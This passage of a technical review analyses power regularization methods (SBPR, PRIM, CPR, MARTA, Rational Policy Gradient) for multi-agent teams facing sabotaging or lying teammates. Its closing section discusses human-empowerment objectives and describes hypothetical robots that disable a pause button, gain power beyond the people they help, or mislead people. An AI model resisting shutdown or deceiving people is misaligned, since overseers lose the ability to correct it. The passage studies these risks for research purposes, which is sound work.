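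The difference from the baseline is much larger than the spread between runs, but the difference between PRIM and SBPR is less clear. PRIM did better for agent 0 and slightly worse for agent 1, and SBPR's results for agent 0 varied a lot. Li and Dennis attribute PRIM's advantage for agent 0 to its less noisy training data. This explanation fits the theory, but five runs are weak evidence for it.

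The last three rows are ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes. Trying every action instead of using the learned adversary made little difference, as expected with only six actions, because the adversary is meant to save time in larger games. Without the subtraction, the adversary had more trouble learning the most harmful action, but the agents did no worse. Without the value function, training was so slow that it completed only two million steps in the time allowed, and the agents never learned to make soup. Li and Dennis report only three runs of this ablation in the conference proceedings. They did not ablate random starting states, although they call these crucial for PRIM.

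They also report only one value of λ for this layout. Moving to the private pots lowers reward by 10.5 points and power over each agent by about 130 points, so it should be worthwhile for any λ above about 0.08. The evidence that agents can reach a range of compromises as λ changes therefore comes from the small games.

### Explosion

The second layout, Explosion, is the same kitchen, but the ingredients are now chemicals, and mixing the two kinds causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001. They again ran each method five times, except for the SBPR variant with an adversary that always interacts, which they ran three times.

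| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 | Objective, agents 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 ± 0.4 | 139,950 ± 171,647 | 242,364 ± 182,484 | 90.7 and 80.5 |
| SBPR | 105.0 ± 0.0 | 297,351 ± 148,585 | 78,370 ± 156,414 | 75.2 and 97.1 |
| SBPR, adversary always interacts | 65.5 ± 16.2 | 174 ± 176 | 218 ± 213 | 65.5 and 65.5 |
| PRIM | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 138 ± 3 | 132 ± 41 | 94.2 and 94.2 |

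PRIM removed more than 99.9% of the power and gave up about as many points as before. An explosion loses 100,000 points, so giving up 10.5 points to avoid one is worthwhile if the baseline team would cause an explosion more than about once in 10,000 episodes.

SBPR didn't make the team safer on average. The power over its two agents adds up to about 376,000, compared with 382,000 for the baseline, and its task reward is as high as the baseline's. The standard deviations are large mostly because the agent that uses the shared pot, and is therefore exposed to its teammate's mistakes, varies between runs. SBPR's figures almost exactly match four runs in which agent 0 faced a power of about 370,000 and a fifth in which agent 1 faced about 390,000. If that is what happened, one agent in every run was in about as much danger as under the baseline.

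Li and Dennis expected SBPR to fail here because sabotage is so rare, and they say it did better than expected, which is hard to reconcile with the table. They also report that SBPR needed a lot of tuning, including tighter limits on each update and a longer period of exploration. With some settings the agents ignored power entirely, and with others they formed an assembly line that avoided explosions but was worse than PRIM's solution.

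In the remaining variant, they replaced the learned adversary with one that always chooses "interact", the action that puts an ingredient in the pot. Power fell to about the same level as with PRIM, but the team lost more than a third of its task reward. Li and Dennis explain that a learned adversary is harmless at first, so the agents have time to learn to cook before explosions become a regular problem. The fixed adversary is effective from the start, so the agents don't get that time.

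This suggests that SBPR might work better with less sabotage early in training. Zhao et al. (2022) did something similar in *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, where a virtual coach adjusts how often teammates crash during training. In their grid-world and StarCraft II experiments, an adaptive crash rate worked better than a fixed one.

### Failure, attack and changed incentives

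The Overcooked experiments test only part of the claim that one penalty covers failures, attacks and changed incentives. Li and Dennis measured the harm from the worst possible action at a single step, which is closest to a brief attack. They didn't test a teammate that fails for many steps or one that has learned a different goal.

PRIM's low-power strategy protects the team from a wrong ingredient, but the soup counts suggest that it doesn't help when an agent simply stops working. Two agents at private pots make 8 soups, so they probably make 4 each, and an agent at the shared pot makes 5. If one agent stops for the whole episode without spoiling anything, PRIM's team still makes 4 soups, whichever agent stops. The baseline team makes 4 if the agent at the shared pot stops and 5 if the other one does, so PRIM's team does no better in the first case and worse in the second. The shared pot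 was not a bottleneck like the assembly line in the factory example.

Research on other methods also gives reason to doubt that protection against one kind of problem carries over to another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and power grids, with 13 kinds of disturbance. They found that teams robust to disturbed actions could still fail when observations were wrong, and that protection against small disturbances to every agent could fail against a larger disturbance to one. The study didn't test power regularization, and observation errors differ from a misbehaving teammate, but the results make it risky to infer robustness to breakdowns from robustness to a single hostile action.

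In the same study, training settings such as learning rates affected performance more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of 18 tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about the comparison between PRIM and SBPR too, since SBPR's behavior in Explosion depended heavily on tuning.

The 2023 experiments compared the two methods only with each other and with training on task reward. The method of Klima and colleagues, presented at the same conference four years earlier, would have been an obvious additional baseline. Their agents learn a value for every combination of actions, so they can look up the worst action a teammate could take without experiencing the sabotage or rewinding a simulator. With two agents and six actions each, Overcooked has only 36 combinations per state. Klima and colleagues also attacked their trained agents at a range of rates, including rates the agents hadn't been trained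 to expect, and their methods still beat standard ones in most cases. A similar test in Overcooked would have shown directly how much reward lower power saves when agents are attacked.

Li and Dennis list other definitions of power as future work, and say they haven't run experiments on games where the agents' interests conflict. They also leave open how to train agents to work with unfamiliar teammates. All their Overcooked teams had two agents, and both could see the full state of the game. Piazza, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization*, later used larger teams with limited vision, but they compared their method with agents trained without it, not with SBPR or PRIM.

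## After 2023: power held through messages, and other ways to make teams robust

Agents with limited vision often have to tell each other what they see, so a teammate can do harm by sending a false message. Piazza and colleagues extended power regularization to cover this with a method called Communicative Power Regularization (CPR). They posted a preprint in April 2024, and the results below come from the expanded version of May 2025.

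### Why an action penalty can miss harmful messages

We measure 1-step adversarial power by letting a co-player take its worst action while the ego agent sees the true state and acts as usual. But a false message changes only what the ego agent believes, and the ego agent then does the damage itself. Suppose a scout that can't physically hurt a delivery robot tells it that a washed-out bridge is safe, and the robot drives into the river. A penalty on physical actions would treat the scout as harmless.

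Piazza and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 measure covers messages if sending one counts as an action. But in some systems communication isn't a separate action. For example, each agent's neural network may pass its internal features to nearby agents, whose networks combine everything they receive. Piazza and colleagues add that individually harmless messages can mislead when combined.

CPR therefore changes the co-player's message as well as its action. In simplified notation, j's power over i is

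$$\text{power}_{\text{CPR}}(i,j) = Q_i(s, m_j, a_j) - \min_{a'_j} Q_i(s, m_j^{\text{adv}}, a'_j),$$

where $Q_i$ is i's expected return, $m_j$ and $a_j$ are j's usual message and action, and $m_j^{\text{adv}}$ is an adversarial message. Piazza and colleagues describe this as the power j holds through actions plus the power it holds through messages. The minimum covers only the actions, so the designer has to supply the adversarial message. If that message is a feeble lie, a dangerous co-player will seem to have little power.

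With more than two agents, CPR penalizes only the power of the strongest co-player. This suits single points of failure better than the mean that Li and Dennis used, but the penalty doesn't change when a weaker co-player loses power. For example, if one teammate could make the ego agent lose 30 points and another could make it lose 29, removing all of the second teammate's power would leave the penalty at 30.

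The reward that Piazza and colleagues implemented is simpler than this definition:

$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{normal}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{sabotaged}}.$$

Dividing it by 1 + λ doesn't change which policy is best, and gives a weighted average of the normal and sabotaged rewards, with weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). PRIM's weights are 1 − λ and λ, so a λ of 0.75 in CPR corresponds to about 0.43 in PRIM. The normal reward's weight stays positive however large λ is, so the agent never gains by doing worse when nobody attacks.

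However, this reward only includes the sabotage's immediate effect, while PRIM also counts the value of the state the sabotage leads to. If a false message sends an agent in the wrong direction and the loss comes ten steps later, CPR's reward can fail to include it. The printed equation also has the ego agent taking the same action in both terms. If that were true, a lie could hardly affect the immediate reward, so presumably the agent chooses again after receiving the adversarial message.

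### Grid Coverage

In the largest experiment, agents explore a 24×24 grid and earn a point for each cell no agent has visited before. They see only their surroundings and share information with agents in range. Some agents are adversaries that use the communication channel to disrupt the others. Piazza and colleagues set λ to 0.3 and ran 100 trials for each mix of agents. They trained teams of six, then tested them in larger groups without retraining.

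| Adversaries and cooperators | Cooperators' score with CPR | Without CPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 257.7 | 218.8 |
| 2 and 4 | 204.9 | 93.6 |
| 3 and 3 | 188.9 | 33.5 |
| 6 and 30 | 294.7 | 285.4 |
| 4 and 8 | 242.3 | 116.3 |
| 8 and 16 | 262.3 | 134.2 |
| 12 and 24 | 273.9 | 142.9 |
| 18 and 18 | 232.7 | 61.9 |

CPR helped most when half the agents were adversaries, and most of the gain remained in much larger groups. But in the group with 6 adversaries and 30 cooperators, the score rose by only 3%. Perhaps 30 cooperators cover most of the reachable cells whatever the adversaries send. Piazza and colleagues suggest instead that adversaries were too scarce to matter, but that seems less likely because the ratio was the same in the team of 1 adversary and 5 cooperators, where the score rose by 18%.

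An agent could also avoid the penalty by ignoring all messages, which would make communication useless. To check for this, Piazza and colleagues trained five cooperators with CPR and then switched off their messages. The agents explored more slowly and finished with a lower score, so they had been using the messages.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the penalty itself. CPR exposes agents to adversarial messages during training, which alone might teach them to be careful. The training schedule lists 20 million steps of cooperative training and 20 million of adversarial training, but doesn't specify whether the baseline cooperators could adapt during the second phase. If they couldn't, CPR was compared with a team that had never encountered adversarial messages in training. Every group in the table also contains an adversary, so the results don't show how much CPR reduces performance,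 if at all, when every agent is honest.

### Predator-Prey and Red-Door-Blue-Door

In Predator-Prey, three predators search a 5×5 grid for one prey, and each can see only one cell in every direction. The baseline predators trained cooperatively with their messages always on. They succeeded every time in training, 84% of the time when Piazza and colleagues switched the messages off, and never in a competitive version of the game. Predators trained with CPR succeeded every time in all three conditions.

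The jump from 0% to 100% in the competitive test is hard to interpret. The competitive version changes how the game rewards predators, but a trained policy acts the same way regardless of reward. Something else must have changed, such as the other agents' behavior, but Piazza and colleagues don't describe it. The improvement from 84% to 100% in the test without messages is easier to interpret.

Red-Door-Blue-Door is small enough to show what the agents learned. The team has to open a red door no later than a blue one. If Red opens the red door, Blue can open the blue door and they finish in two steps. But Red may be an opponent, and Blue's only warning is a one-bit message from a third agent that knows whether Red is one. Blue can also open both doors itself, which takes three steps. Finishing at step t gives a reward of 1/(t − 1), so the extra step lowers the reward from 1 to 0.5.

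| Blue's training | Messages | Blue's reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, without CPR | accurate | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| Cooperative, without CPR | adversarial | 0.368 | 3.64 |
| CPR | accurate | 0.464 | 3.00 |
| CPR | adversarial | 0.497 | 3.02 |
| Directly on adversarial messages | adversarial | 0.499 | 3.00 |

With CPR, Blue learned to open both doors itself. This protects Blue from lies but loses more than half the reward when the messages are accurate. CPR therefore improves the average reward only if the messages are adversarial in more than about 80% of episodes. A designer who cares mainly about bad episodes might still want it. The experiment used λ = 0.75, and a smaller value might have suited a team whose messages are usually accurate.

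The baseline in this experiment did not train against adversarial messages. An agent that did, without any power penalty, performed as well as the one with CPR. In this game, CPR therefore provided the benefits of adversarial training, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer it to ordinary adversarial training.

### Training against failures directly

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first posted in August 2025) introduces MARTA, which, like SBPR, makes agents fail during training and leaves the team's reward unchanged. Unlike SBPR, MARTA learns when to make them fail. At each step, an extra agent called the Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one member to fail. Another agent, the Adversary, then controls that member, acting either at random or as harmfully as it can. The Switcher is rewarded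 when the team does badly, but it either loses a fixed amount of reward for each failure or can cause only a limited number, so it learns to save failures for the moments when they do the most harm. In a traffic game, it concentrated them at intersections and at the places where cars enter and leave.

This could help in Explosion, where the rarity of sabotage hampered SBPR. A Switcher could learn to strike just as the tomato agent passes the onion pot. It can also strike on several steps in a row, while 1-step adversarial power leaves out longer failures. But the team no longer trains for a particular rate of failure, because the Switcher strikes wherever the damage exceeds the penalty for striking, even if such a failure would almost never happen.

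Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperative teams, and tested the teams with agent failures. Final returns rose by 11% in the traffic game, 21% in a pursuit game, 45% in a foraging game, and 115% and 9% in two StarCraft scenarios. When failures in the pursuit game were triggered at random instead of by the Switcher, the team did much worse, which suggests that the timing of failures matters. MARTA performed about as well as EIR, an earlier method for coping with hostile teammates, when the same agent failed in training and testing, and better when any agent could fail at any moment. These results are averages of only three training runs, and the proofs that MARTA converges don't cover the deep neural networks used in the experiments.

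In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) train teams to handle failures of both action and information. They divide the team into two groups, hide one group from the other and disturb the actions that coordinate them. Their teams did better than those trained with earlier robust methods, including when some agents were missing.

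MARTA disables one agent at a time, and the power penalty also considers co-players one by one, so both can overlook joint failures. If either of two teammates can open a gate, neither alone has any power over an agent waiting outside, but together they can keep it out. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) search for the group of agents whose failure would hurt a large team most in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. There are too many possible groups to try them all, so they use an approximate method, which found more damaging groups than competing methods did in 17 of 18 tasks.

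### Keeping the adversary rational

Training against a harmful teammate can also fail if the teammate is too harmful. In a cooperative game, an adversary trained to lower its partner's reward can block the task. The partner then has nothing to learn, since no response would help. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. Michael Dennis co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 proposal.

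Their solution is to require that the adversary's policy be a best response to at least one policy its partner could have. Suppose the partner chooses A or B. The adversary has one action that goes well with A, another that goes well with B, and a third that takes a point from both of them whatever the partner does. An unrestricted adversary always picks the third. Under the new rule it can't, because that action is never a best response. It can still choose the action that goes with B when the partner plays A, which teaches the partner not to rely on A alone.

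To enforce the rule, Rational Policy Gradient gives each adversary a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to earn as much as it can with its manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its own behavior will affect the adversary's next learning step, and adjusts that behavior so that what the adversary learns will cause trouble for the real partner. The manipulators are no longer needed after training.

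Lauffer and colleagues applied Rational Policy Gradient to a method that looks for different ways to play by rewarding agents for scoring well with their usual partner and badly with others. In a standard Overcooked kitchen, the original method produced agents that scored 240 with their usual partner and 1.25 with others. The agents scored badly with others because they stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop the other agent from finishing a dish, not because they had found incompatible strategies. With Rational Policy Gradient, agents scored 240 both with their usual partner and with others.

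Rational Policy Gradient and power regularization address different problems, so a designer might well want both. Rational Policy Gradient prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners who are still trying to do well at something. Lauffer and colleagues also tested their agents against unrestricted saboteurs in a coin-collecting game, and every agent scored zero because the saboteur refused to collect any coins. Power regularization keeps the saboteur in training but limits its influence through λ.

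None of the papers cited here compares its method directly with SBPR or PRIM, and the result of such a comparison would depend on the kind of failure. Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish robustness, which is how well a team does while a disturbance continues, from resilience, which is how well it recovers from the disturbed state once the disturbance stops. The power penalty is closer to resilience because it accounts for only one bad step. Under severe disturbances, robustness and resilience were only weakly related, and some teams that recovered well from bad states failed when the disturbance persisted. Low 1-step power is therefore weak evidence that a team can cope with a teammate that keeps failing.

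Li and colleagues also raised robustness by 35% on average just by choosing better training settings. Although the tasks were different, this gain is as large as several of MARTA's, so a fair comparison would have to tune every method equally well.

### AI systems that manage human power

Heitzig and Potham also build a measure of power into an agent's objective, but they want the agent to increase the power of the people around it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed the approach, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derived a revised metric from a list of desirable properties.

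The metric starts with $C_h^g$, the probability that person h attains goal g, reduced if it takes a long time. Unlike POWER, it doesn't assume that the person acts optimally, and uses a model of how people actually behave. A person's power, and the power of everyone together, are then

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \big(C_h^g\big)^{\zeta}, \qquad P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

Someone who is sure to attain whichever of k goals they choose has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit, but a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes between them gives none. The parameter ξ protects people who have little power. If two people have one bit each and ξ = 1, no gain for one of them can make up for taking away the other's only choice. The AI system favors actions that keep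 P high over the long run.

In the 2025 experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a small grid. The robot had no information about where the person wanted to go, and its only objective was to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

Power regularization protects the learning agent from others, while Heitzig and Potham's objective has the agent serve others. The two can conflict, for example over a pause button. If a pause would lower a robot's expected reward, a person who can press the button has power over the robot, so the penalty from 2023 would give the robot a reason to prefer situations in which the button has less effect. Heitzig and Potham's objective counts the ability to pause the robot as part of the person's power, so their robot usually leaves the button working.

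It doesn't always do so. In one of Heitzig and Potham's numerical examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot keeps the pause button enabled only if it expects the person to press it less than about once in 11 steps. It usually disables a button that would destroy it, since the person would then lose its help for good. Heitzig and Potham list other possible side effects. The robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about each other's behavior if false beliefs helped them reach their goals.

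They are not sure that these effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase human power as the metric measures it. But they also expect the metric to miss some important aspects of power, so this is not very reassuring.

A very helpful robot can leave people unable to manage without it, much like the agents on the assembly line. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might stop working or start minimizing human power at any step, which would give it a reason to avoid making people too dependent on it. This resembles the threat of sabotage in SBPR, except that the possible saboteur is the learning agent itself and the aim is to limit its power over others. They have not yet tested the idea.
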